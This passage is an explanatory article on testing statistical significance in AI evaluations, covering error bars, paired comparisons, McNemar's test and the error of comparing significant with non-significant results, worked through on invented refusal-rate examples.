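# Statistical significance of differences between models and subgroups in AI evaluations

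## What a score, an error bar and a significance test say

In an AI evaluation, a model works through a set of questions, prompts or tasks, and a program, a person or a second model marks its output. The score is the average of those marks. Readers usually want to know whether one model does better than another, or whether training changed a model's score. The usual tool is a test of statistical significance, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance alone would easily produce. Such tests grew out of the analysis of experiments in the early twentieth century, but developers of language models were late to adopt them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that the industry habit was to print the highest score in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead was statistically significant.

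Most of what follows uses an invented example in which an evaluator sends the same 500 harmless prompts to two models. Model A refuses 60 of them and model B refuses 45, so their refusal rates are 12% and 9%. These are all false refusals, since the prompts are harmless. Model A refused more often than model B on those prompts that day. To conclude more than that, the evaluator would have to know how the models would respond to the same prompts a second time, and how much the result depends on these particular 500. But the evaluator must first decide whether the claim is about these prompts or about harmless prompts in general.

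### Two sources of chance in one score

Call each prompt an item, and give it a 1 if the model refuses and a 0 if it answers. The score is the average of these marks over the n items. Miller splits the mark on item i into two pieces:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average mark the model would get on that item over endless repetitions (in the example, its probability of refusing that prompt), and ε_i is the luck of the one answer the evaluator happened to collect. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt with x_i = 0.3 draws a refusal on about three runs in ten. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, then has two parts as well:

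Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Var(x) measures how much x varies between items. E(σ²) is the variance of the answers to a single item, averaged over the items. For a 0-or-1 mark, that variance is x(1 − x), which is largest for a prompt that the model refuses half the time and zero for one that it always or never refuses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between items data noise and the variation between answers to the same item prediction noise.

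Data noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the evaluation never reveals it. Wang imagines two models that each give fixed answers to 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun produces the same scores. But if each question drawn has an even chance of being one the model gets right, the number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a different and equally good set of questions could well reverse the order. Researchers who run an evaluation five times and report the spread of the five scores are therefore measuring only prediction noise. Wang finds this mistake in the error bars of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

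Asking each item K times and averaging the answers divides E(σ²) by K but does not change Var(x). How much this reduces the total variance depends on the benchmark. In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6, so repetition can remove up to two thirds of the variance. The reduction can be much smaller on real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 LeetCode programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

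Their runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), and the result probably depends on this setting. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can therefore turn prediction noise, which averaging over repeated runs would remove, into data noise, which remains. It also changes the behaviour being tested, and Miller advises against doing it to get tighter error bars.

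### From a score to an interval

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For independently drawn items, Miller computes it from the spread of the marks around the score s̄:

SE = √[ Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

When every mark is 0 or 1 and p is the observed proportion, this reduces to a formula that needs only the score and the number of items:

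SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The shortcut is valid only when each mark is 0 or 1. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models also applied it to fractional scores, but Miller points out that this tends to give error bars that are too wide.

For model A the SE is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points; for model B it is 1.28 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 SE on either side of the estimate, which gives 9.2% to 14.8% for A and 6.5% to 11.5% for B. If evaluators kept drawing fresh sets of prompts and computing intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the long series of intervals, not any single interval in it.

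Since the claim concerns the difference between the models, the difference needs an SE of its own. If each model had received its own 500 prompts, the two errors would be independent and their squares would add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.45² + 1.28²) = 1.94 points

The difference is 3 points and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8. (Where both models answer the same prompts, a paired comparison, item by item, usually gives a smaller SE.)

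### The p-value, and what a large one leaves open

Dividing the difference by its SE gives a z-score, here 3 / 1.94 = 1.55, which converts into a p-value of 0.12. This means that if the two models had the same true refusal rate, and the calculation's other assumptions held (independent prompts, honest reporting, and a comparison that nobody picked out because it looked striking), a difference of 3 points or more in either direction would appear in about 12% of such evaluations. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. That threshold corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction and to a 95% interval that excludes zero.

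A p-value of 0.12 does not mean there is a 12% probability that the models are equal. The p-value is calculated by assuming they are equal, so it cannot also be the probability that they are. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar reject that reading and the related one that p is the probability that chance alone produced the data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

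Reading "not significant" as "no difference" probably does more damage. In the invented case, the best single estimate is still 3 points. A true difference of 6 points is as far from the observed 3 as zero is, so on this calculation the data fit "A refuses 6 points more" just as well as "no difference", with the same p-value of 0.12. The evaluation therefore shows neither a 6-point difference nor equality. Greenland and colleagues point out that, unless the observed difference is exactly zero, a p-value above 0.05 does not justify saying that a study found no effect, and that a confidence interval shows how many other values the data allow.

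How likely the evaluation was to notice a difference in the first place is its power: the probability that the test comes out significant when a true difference of a stated size exists. If the true rates really were 12% and 9%, two separate sets of 500 prompts would produce a significant result only about 34% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed. With one answer per item, separate prompts for each model, a 5% significance level and the customary target of 80% power, it becomes

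n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected. For δ = 0.03 and the rates above, n comes to a little over 1,600 prompts per model. Turned round, the same formula shows that 500 prompts per model can reliably detect a difference of about 5.4 points and not much less. An evaluator can do this sum beforehand, with rates guessed from earlier evaluations, and it may show that the planned test is not worth running.

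A large sample can also make a small difference statistically significant. With 50,000 prompts per model, refusal rates of 12.0% and 11.5% would differ significantly (p is about 0.014), though half a percentage point may not matter in practice. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance, and that a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, is only weak evidence of a difference. Any report of a comparison should therefore include the difference and its confidence interval, whatever the p-value.

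### Choosing the target before the formula

So far "the true refusal rate" has meant the rate over all the prompts from which the 500 might have come, but it can also mean the rate on the 500 themselves. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance over the wider universe of similar items.

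The two targets usually share an estimate, the plain average, and differ in how much chance surrounds it. For the wider universe both kinds of noise count. For the fixed set, data noise drops out: anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same items, so their difficulty is a fact about the benchmark and no longer an accident of the draw. With N items and R runs of each, Zhou and colleagues write the variances as

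wider universe: [Var(x) + E(σ²)/R] / N

fixed set: E(σ²) / (N × R)

Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, its summary of AI 800-3, notes. In the invented comparison, suppose that a quarter of the variance of a single answer is prediction noise, which is about the median share in Zhou's data. The counts are still 60 and 45, but on the fixed 500 prompts the SE of the difference falls by half, to 0.97 points. The interval then runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and p is about 0.002. Model A refuses more of these 500 prompts than B does, but whether it refuses more harmless prompts in general remains open. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never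 solves the rest, so its score on that set has no sampling error.

An evaluator who has not chosen between estimating generalized accuracy (on new problems) and benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set) can end up with an interval that suits neither. Zhou's team ran 99 problems five times each. Treating the results as 495 independent answers gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy and about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy. With a single run per item, the ordinary standard error formula, √[p(1 − p)/n], gives the right interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The narrower interval cannot be computed from one run, because one answer per item does not separate variation between items from variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item were enough to separate them.

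Researchers disagree about how often the fixed set is the right target. Ye accepts it for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a fixed collection of items, and reserves the wider target for problems that represent a population of tasks. Wang accepts a fixed set only where the items matter in themselves, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem, and thinks most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability.

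A leaderboard needs only benchmark accuracy if it serves as a record of how models scored on a public set of items. Most people who consult one, however, want to know which model will do better on their own work, so the right target for them is accuracy on the wider range of problems that the benchmark samples. That target leaves much more of the ranking uncertain. When Zhou's team accounted for the sampling of problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their 16-model leaderboard were statistically unresolved. This result comes from one benchmark of 99 problems, and with so few problems, an unresolved difference is weak evidence that two models are equal.

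Under Ye's criterion, most safety claims require an estimate of generalized accuracy. "This model refuses requests for help with a weapon," for example, covers requests that nobody has written yet. Even an interval for generalized accuracy may be too optimistic here, because it describes random draws from requests like those in the test, while an attacker looks for requests that are unlike them. Accuracy on the fixed set is enough for a narrower claim, such as that a new version now refuses the 200 listed requests that its predecessor answered.

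A claim about users concerns the prompts they send, in the proportions they send them. Prompts written for a benchmark come from a different population, and a standard error doesn't correct for that difference. Similar caution applies to other samples that weren't drawn at random. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems rather than a random sample, so they call generalising their results beyond those problems an idealisation.

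### Models, subgroups, gaps and gains

In a comparison, "model" is best defined as one version of a system in one configuration, including its temperature and any standing instructions, because changing any of these can change x for every item. A subgroup is a subset of the items or of the people they come from, such as prompts about medicine, from older users, or in Swahili. A gap is the difference in one model's results between two subgroups or conditions, such as a refusal rate of 20% in Swahili and 12% in English. A gain is the change in a score after training, with a new version, or with AI help. For AI help, the score is that of the people who received it.

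A gap or a gain has an SE, an interval and a p-value, just like the difference between A and B. If the two sides are measured on separate, independent items, the squares of their SEs add as before. But subgroups are usually small. If only 50 of the 500 prompts are in Swahili and model A refuses 6 of them, the rate is again 12%, but the SE is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 3% to 21%.

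## Why a significant and a non-significant result need not differ

Comparing the p-values of two gaps does not test whether the gaps differ, because each p-value comes from a test of one gap against zero. Suppose model A refuses prompts about some group significantly more often than neutral prompts, while model B's gap is not significant. These results do not show that A treats the group worse than B does. To claim that the gaps differ, the evaluator has to subtract one from the other and test the result. The difference between two gaps or gains is a difference of differences, and statisticians call a test of it an interaction test.

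### Gelman and Stern's argument

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern gave the mistake its usual name in the title of a four-page paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Their main example also appears in an earlier post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Two independent experiments estimate an effect. One gives 25 with an SE of 10, so z is 2.5 and p is 0.012. The other gives 10, also with an SE of 10, so z is 1 and p is 0.32. The difference between them is 15, and its SE is

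√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

which makes z about 1.1 and p about 0.29. One experiment "found an effect" and the other "found nothing", yet the two results are well within chance of each other.

Comparing the verdicts is misleading here because the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either one, and because the non-significant result is compatible with a large effect. Its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 30, which includes the other experiment's estimate of 25. Gelman remarks that the two effects look so different that people find it hard to believe chance could explain the gap, so they start looking for a cause.

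Even very different p-values can come from results that do not differ significantly. Gelman's 2019 blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* gives the example of p = 0.005 and p = 0.2. Most researchers would call the smaller value very strong evidence and dismiss the larger one. The z-scores are 2.81 and 1.28. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is (2.81 − 1.28)/√2, or 1.1 standard errors. Two runs of the same experiment could easily produce both results, and moving the threshold to 0.01 or 0.1 would not fix this. Gelman argues that the problem is therefore much larger than the familiar complaint that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold because p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 are practically the same result. He notes that any rule with a cut-off has such close cases, including a minimum voting age.

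Suppose the non-significant estimate is exactly zero and the two SEs are equal. The other estimate then differs significantly from it only if its own z-score exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77, which means a two-tailed p-value below about 0.006. In a well-known experiment, the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money participants transferred in a game that involved trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) and no significant effect in a control game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The z-score for the trust game was about 1.75, far below 2.77. The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that they never tested the interaction, which is whether oxytocin's effect differed between the two games.

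One of Gelman and Stern's applied examples comes from research on sexual orientation. The psychologist Anthony Bogaert reported that men with more biological older brothers were more likely to be homosexual, and that no other sibling characteristic, such as the number of older sisters, had a significant association. News coverage repeated this as a finding about brothers. In a 2006 post, *Homosexuality and the number of older brothers and sisters*, Gelman asked why the finding would apply to brothers and not sisters. He could not do an exact test, because the coefficients came from one regression and were not independent, but from the published graph he strongly doubted that the brother and sister coefficients differed significantly. The simpler hypothesis that the total number of older siblings matters, whatever their sex, seemed to fit the data equally well. Gelman allowed that Bogaert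 might still be right.

Here the untested difference was the theory's main prediction. The theory proposes an immune reaction in the mother as the mechanism. Vilsmeier, Kossmeier and colleagues explain that this mechanism implies a stronger association for older brothers than for older sisters. A significant result for brothers alone is therefore not enough to support the theory.

### How often equal effects get opposite verdicts

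Suppose that two models have exactly the same true gap. The evaluator tests each on its own independent prompts, and each test has power P to detect a gap of that size. Model A comes out significant and model B does not with probability P(1 − P). The opposite outcome is equally likely, so

Pr(opposite verdicts) = 2P(1 − P)

When two identical models are tested independently, each with a power of 0.5, the chance that exactly one result is significant is 50%, its highest possible value. The chance is still 32% at the customary power of 0.8, and 18% at 0.9. An evaluator who planned both tests at a power of 0.8 and took one significant and one non-significant result as evidence that the models differ would therefore find a spurious difference almost one time in three.

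*When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from the online guide Statistics Done Wrong, describes two invented drugs, Fixitol and Solvix, that work equally well and are each tested against a placebo with 50% power. The trials may well show a significant benefit for Fixitol but not for Solvix. If the researchers repeated both trials, they would be just as likely to find the reverse.

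Comparing verdicts is in effect a test of whether the two gaps differ, but one with a false positive rate of up to 50%. A direct test of the difference, at the usual level, has a false positive rate of 5% whatever the power of the separate tests. To bring the rate for opposite verdicts down to 5%, each separate test would need a power of more than 97%. (It is also low when power is very low, simply because nearly everything then comes out non-significant. If both true gaps are zero, P is 0.05 and the verdicts disagree 9.5% of the time.)

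When the true gaps do differ, the test results can also rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose model B has the larger true gap, so its test has a power of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for model A. The chance that only A's gap is significant is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If both models answer the same prompts, their results tend to be positively correlated, which makes it less common for only one gap to be significant.

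### Two refusal gaps

An evaluation might test models A and B on 400 prompts about a group and 400 neutral prompts each, with different prompts for each model and all 1,600 prompts independent.

| | Refusal rate, prompts about the group | Refusal rate, neutral prompts | Gap (points) | SE (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 10% | 5 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 13% | 10% | 3 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
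| A's gap minus B's gap | | | 2 | 3.2 | 0.54 |

The squares of the SEs add here too, so all four cells contribute to the SE of the difference between the gaps:

√(2.33² + 2.25²) = 3.24 points

The 95% interval for the difference of differences runs from −4.4 to 8.4 points, so model A's gap might be 8 points larger than model B's or 4 points smaller. The headline "model A is biased against the group, model B is not" would depend on a difference of eight refusals, between 52 (13% of 400 prompts) and 60 (15%).

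Given model A's results, the two gaps would not differ significantly even if model B's gap were zero. For a significant difference, B would have to refuse prompts about the group about one percentage point *less* often than neutral ones.

An evaluation of this size would also often give a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other even if the models did not differ. If both models had true refusal rates of 14% on prompts about the group and 10% on neutral ones, each test would have a power of about 41%, and exactly one of the two results would be significant in about 49% of such evaluations.

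Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, gives a similar example with people instead of prompts. Two groups of 120 participants answer yes or no to a dilemma, with half of each group in condition A and half in condition B. In the first group, 35 of 60 participants say yes in condition A and 20 of 60 in condition B (p = 0.006). In the second group, the counts are 30 and 23 (p = 0.20). The effect is 25 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, but the interaction test, which compares the two effects, gives p = 0.29. Vanhove warns researchers to consider chance before explaining such a contrast by the participants' culture or age. The same caution applies to explaining a contrast between language models by their training data.

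The direct test has low power, so the p-value of 0.54 leaves open whether the models treat the group alike. The same problem arises when comparing an experiment with its repetition. *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) showed that a test of whether two studies found the same effect has less power than either study had to find the effect.

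The loss of power comes from the factor √2. A test has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. If the effects in two equally precise studies differ by that same amount, the difference is 2.8/√2, or about 2, standard errors of the difference, and the power to detect it is about 51%. To detect it with 80% power, each study alone would need a power of about 98%, which is the figure Hedges and Schauer cite. Many evaluations large enough to detect a gap in one model are therefore too small to determine whether two models' gaps differ. The evaluator in the example can report both gaps, the 2-point difference between them and its interval, and leave open which model has the larger gap.

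### Same verdict, different effects

Two significant results can also differ significantly from each other. Gelman and Stern illustrate this with a third, much larger study, an example that a Lancaster University post about their paper retells. To continue the example above, suppose the large study estimates the effect at 2.5 with an SE of 1. It then has the same z-score (2.5) and p-value as the experiment that found 25 with an SE of 10. But the effect in that experiment is ten times as large, and the difference of 22.5 has an SE of about 10, so the difference is significant (p is about 0.03). A reader who looked only at the significance of each result would wrongly conclude that the studies agree.

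The same thing happens with models. Suppose, again with 400 prompts per cell, that model A refuses 25% of the prompts about the group and model B refuses 15%, while both refuse 10% of the neutral prompts. Both gaps are significant. A summary that "both models show significant bias" is true, but it omits that A's gap is 15 points and B's is 5. The 10-point difference between the gaps has an SE of 3.5 points (p is about 0.005).

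Two non-significant results can also differ, most easily when the effects point in opposite directions. Suppose model A refuses 14% of the prompts about the group, model B refuses 7%, and each refuses 10% of neutral prompts. A's gap is then +4 points (p is about 0.08) and B's is −3 points (p is about 0.13). Neither gap is significant, but the 7-point difference between them is significant (SE 3.0, p about 0.02). An evaluator who stopped at the separate tests would report that neither model treats the group differently, and would miss fairly good evidence that the models treat it differently from each other.

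Hedges and Schauer see the same misreading in discussions of replication, where people often say a replication succeeded if both results were significant or neither was, and failed if only one was.

Several non-significant results can also hide an effect common to all of them. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), a paper on the choice of language in multilingual reasoning, tested an effect on accuracy separately in 19 languages and found it significant in none of them after correcting for the number of tests. Pooled over all 4,628 items, the effect was a gain of 2.27 percentage points (p = 0.0014). Assuming an equal number of items per language, those figures imply an SE of about 3 points for a single language, so a test in one language had only about an 11% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.27 points. Finding no significant effect in any language after the correction was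 therefore likely even if the gain was the same everywhere. The paper also found a drop of 5.65 points in Maltese that was significant before the correction (p = 0.049) but not after it (p = 0.307), so it would have been wrong to report Maltese as the one language with an effect.

A pair of p-values also doesn't show whether the two results come from the same people or items, which can affect whether they differ significantly. In another of Vanhove's examples, scores on two language tests correlate at 0.50 in one group of 30 learners (p = 0.005) and at 0.10 in a different group of 30 (p = 0.60). These correlations do not differ significantly (p = 0.10). If a single group of 30 instead takes three tests, and German scores correlate at 0.50 with English scores and at 0.10 with French scores, the separate p-values are the same as before. But if the English and French scores correlate with each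 other at 0.70, the difference between the two correlations is significant (p = 0.002). For a similar reason, checking whether two error bars overlap is not a reliable way to judge a difference.

### How common the mistake is

The best-known count of papers that compare significance levels instead of testing the difference between effects comes from neuroscience. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 behavioural, systems and cognitive neuroscience papers from 2009 and 2010, covering every such paper in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience* and *Neuron* and those in every fourth issue of *The Journal of Neuroscience*. In 157 of them, the researchers compared two effects in a way that could have led to this error. Of these, 78 reported the interaction test and 79 made the error at least once. The proportion of errors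 was near half in most of the journals and somewhat higher in *Nature*, with seven errors to three correct analyses. In a further 120 papers in cellular and molecular neuroscience, none used the correct procedure to compare effect sizes, and at least 25 used the wrong one.

A paper was counted as an error for a single faulty comparison, which might have been incidental to its main claim, so these counts do not mean that half of the conclusions were false. In about a third of the error cases, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant, for instance because the two effects were enormously different. In the other two thirds, they could not tell from the published information, and the non-significant effect pointed in the same direction as the significant one, so the claimed difference could easily be due to chance.

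The situations they describe have close counterparts in AI evaluation. Some papers compared a treated group with a control group, as an evaluator might compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Others compared scores before and after a treatment. Others found a significant effect in one of several brain areas and called it specific to that area, as an evaluator might call a bias specific to one language.

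Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest possible reasons why the error appears in leading journals. Interaction tests take up space and look complicated to general readers, and researchers' confidence tends to drop abruptly once p rises above 0.05. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also suspect that some researchers report the separate significance tests because the interaction was not significant.

The same error is common in claims about subgroups. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) examined 147 biology articles from 2019 that reported data by sex. In 53, the researchers claimed that females and males had responded differently to a treatment or other factor, but only 16 of the 53 reported a significant interaction. In 24, the researchers had tested the effect separately in each sex and inferred a difference because it was significant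 in one and not in the other.

Among the 41 articles that drew a conclusion about such effects without an interaction test, 88% concluded that the sexes differed. Testing each sex separately can easily give one significant and one non-significant result, which would lead to this pattern, though researchers may also be more likely to report a difference than a similarity. Both surveys cover biology, so their percentages do not apply to AI papers. In a 2025 blog post, *The difference between models drive time vs fatality edition*, Wheeler says that comparing significance instead of testing the difference is one of the most common mistakes he criticizes as a peer reviewer, and he associates it with social scientists who invent a reason why an effect differs between two models.

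### The objection that the effect is real anyway

Some researchers regard the extra test as a formality when they already have good reason to believe in the difference. A dispute at the journal *Cognition* was about this. In 2014 the journal published a paper by Costa and colleagues on the foreign-language effect, the idea that the wording of a choice sways people less when they read it in a foreign language. Participants chose between a sure option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as gains or as losses. In the first study, 42 of 62 people who read the problem in Spanish, their native language, took the sure option under the gain wording, and 21 of 62 did under the loss wording. Among those who read it in English, the counts were 41 of 61 and 31 of 62. The wording therefore made a difference of 34 percentage points in Spanish and 17 in English. Costa's team tested the two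 languages separately, obtained p = 0.001 and p = 0.05, and concluded that the effect was much smaller in the foreign language.

Wickelmaier (2015), in *On not testing the foreign-language effect*, ran the missing test on the original counts. He used odds, the number of people who took the sure option divided by the number who did not. The gain wording multiplied the odds by 4.10 in Spanish and by 2.05 in English. The ratio of the two is 2.00, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 5.72. The interval includes 1, which would mean that the wording mattered equally in both languages, so the study does not establish a difference. In percentage points, the difference is 17 with an SE of 12, and p is about 0.17. Wickelmaier repeated the calculation for four more studies from the original paper. All five ratios were above 1, as the theory predicts, but every interval included 1, though one only barely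 did.

*Cognition* rejected his comment. The editor was convinced that the effect was real and doubted that readers would gain from the exchange. Wickelmaier replied that his comment was about the missing test, not about whether the effect existed, and that a researcher's conviction cannot replace a test. The editor eventually agreed that the analysis had a serious problem, and Costa's team published a corrigendum that combined all five studies and found a significant foreign-language effect.

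The right test on enough data thus gave the editor's belief some support. But a significant combined effect does not make the effect significant in each study, as Wickelmaier points out, and the original paper had drawn conclusions study by study. For example, it reported a foreign-language effect in a problem about a discount and none in a problem about a lost ticket or lost money. This again compares a significant result with a non-significant one, and each result is now a difference of differences. A rough test of that contrast, based on the intervals Wickelmaier published, gives a p-value of about 0.16.

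Gelman discussed the case in 2015 and agreed with Wickelmaier, but he did not want journals to reject every claim that lacks strong statistical evidence. He argued that if a result is convincing for some other reason, the article can report that the comparison is not significant and explain why the researchers believe the result anyway. An evaluator could do the same with the two refusal gaps. If transcripts or knowledge of the training data suggest that model A is more biased, the evaluator can present that evidence alongside the measured difference of 2 points and its interval of −4.4 to 8.4.

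## Comparing two models on the same questions

The standard error of 1.94 points for the difference between models A and B was calculated as if each model had received its own 500 prompts, but both models answered the same prompts, as in most evaluations. Many models refuse some harmless prompts, such as a question about the safe dose of a painkiller, while almost none refuse a request for a soup recipe. If the sample contains many prompts of the first kind, both refusal rates rise and the difference between them changes little. The formula for separate prompts does not account for this shared variation, so it usually gives too wide a margin of error.

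### The paired standard error

A paired comparison works from the individual items. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts B's mark from A's to get a difference d_i, then treats the n differences as a single sample with average d. Miller gives the SE of that average as

SE = √[ Σ(d_i − d)² / (n − 1) / n ]

This paired SE also follows from the correlation r between the two models' marks:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

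If r is zero, this is the unpaired SE used for separate prompts, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A positive r makes the SE smaller. If the two models tended to refuse different kinds of prompt, r could be negative, which would make the SE larger. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. He calls the resulting reduction in variance "free".

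The two refusal rates do not determine r. For that, the evaluator has to count how often the models refused the same prompt. Suppose the counts are these:

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A answers | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The difference d_i is +1 on 25 prompts, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 465. Its square is therefore 1 wherever the models disagree and 0 elsewhere. If D is the share of items on which they disagree, the average square is D, and the variance of the observed difference is

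Var(A − B) = (D − d²) / n

For large n, dividing by n or n − 1 makes no practical difference. Here D is 35/500, or 0.07, and d is 0.03, so the SE is √[(0.07 − 0.0009)/500], or 1.18 points. The z-score is 2.55, p is 0.011 and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. The correlation is 0.64.

The unpaired calculation gave a z-score of 1.55 and a p-value of 0.12 for the same two rates. It is the right calculation when the models answered separate sets of prompts, and it is a fallback when the item-level results are missing. When those results are available for a shared set of prompts, it ignores information about which prompts were difficult for the models.

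### McNemar's test and the sign-flip test

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for two yes-or-no results on the same items. It uses only the items on which the models disagree. If A and B were equally likely to refuse, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with A the refuser half the time. With b items that only A refused and c that only B refused, the z-score is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (25 − 10) / √35 = 2.54

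and p is again 0.011. The formula differs from the paired z-score only in leaving out d², because it calculates the variance on the assumption that the true difference is zero.

The 465 prompts on which the models behaved alike do not affect the p-value from McNemar's test, but they do affect the size of the difference. A 25–10 split among 500 prompts is a difference of 3 percentage points. The same split among 50,000 prompts would be a difference of 0.03 points, with the same p-value.

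The exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of a z-score. Thirty-five fair tosses produce 10 or fewer heads with probability 0.0083, and doubling this to allow for a split in either direction gives p = 0.017.

A sign-flip permutation test gives the same p-value by shuffling. In each round, the evaluator swaps the two models' marks on each prompt with probability one half, then recalculates the difference in refusal rates. After perhaps 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds with a difference of at least 3 points in either direction. Swapping has no effect where the models agree, so the result again depends only on the 35 prompts where they disagree, and p is about 0.017. Unlike McNemar's test, this test also works when marks are fractions, such as partial credit or an average over several runs. Wang describes the same idea as a mixed model that gives A's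 answer or B's at random on each question. Wang also shows that, in large samples, this kind of test, the paired SE and the bootstrap (which redraws the items many times with replacement) give nearly the same result.

Recent AI papers tend to use the exact version of McNemar's test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of models on the same items. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses it to compare two prompts and adds an interval for each paired difference. Some statisticians think the exact test is a poor default. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the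 exact test and 4.3% for the simple z-version. The z-version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%.

The exact test is more cautious, so it has less power. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, paired results differed for 22 of 161 patients, split 16 to 6, and p is 0.033 by the z-version and 0.053 by the exact test. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the refusal example, the mid-p value is 0.017 − 0.005, or about 0.011 before rounding the inputs. A's refusal rate is significantly higher by all three versions, so the choice matters mainly when the result is close or the disagreements are few.

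### Galleon and Dreadnought

Miller illustrates paired comparisons with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. In the example, an organisation is choosing between them for coding and mathematical work, and has their scores on MATH (mathematics problems), HumanEval (Python programming) and MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages).

| | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (SE) | 95% interval | Correlation |
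|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, by slightly larger margins than Galleon's lead on MATH, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. (The standard error for MGSM accounts for the test repeating each problem in several languages.) Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is the better model overall.

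The results don't fully support that conclusion. The interval for HumanEval includes a 7-point lead for Dreadnought, so the result is weak evidence that the models are equal at programming. Galleon's advantage is also 5.2 points larger on MATH than on MGSM, with an SE of √(0.7² + 1.7²), or 1.8 points, and p is about 0.005. On these figures, Galleon's advantage on MATH does not extend to MGSM, so the organisation would do better to choose a model by the kind of mathematics it needs.

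### When a report gives only the two rates

Many reports give scores without item-level results. A reader can then work out a range for the paired z-score, since d is known and D has limits. A refused 15 more prompts than B, so the models must disagree on at least 15. They disagree most if no prompt drew a refusal from both, which makes 60 + 45, or 105, disagreements. With rates above 50%, the limit comes instead from the prompts that the models answered. In general,

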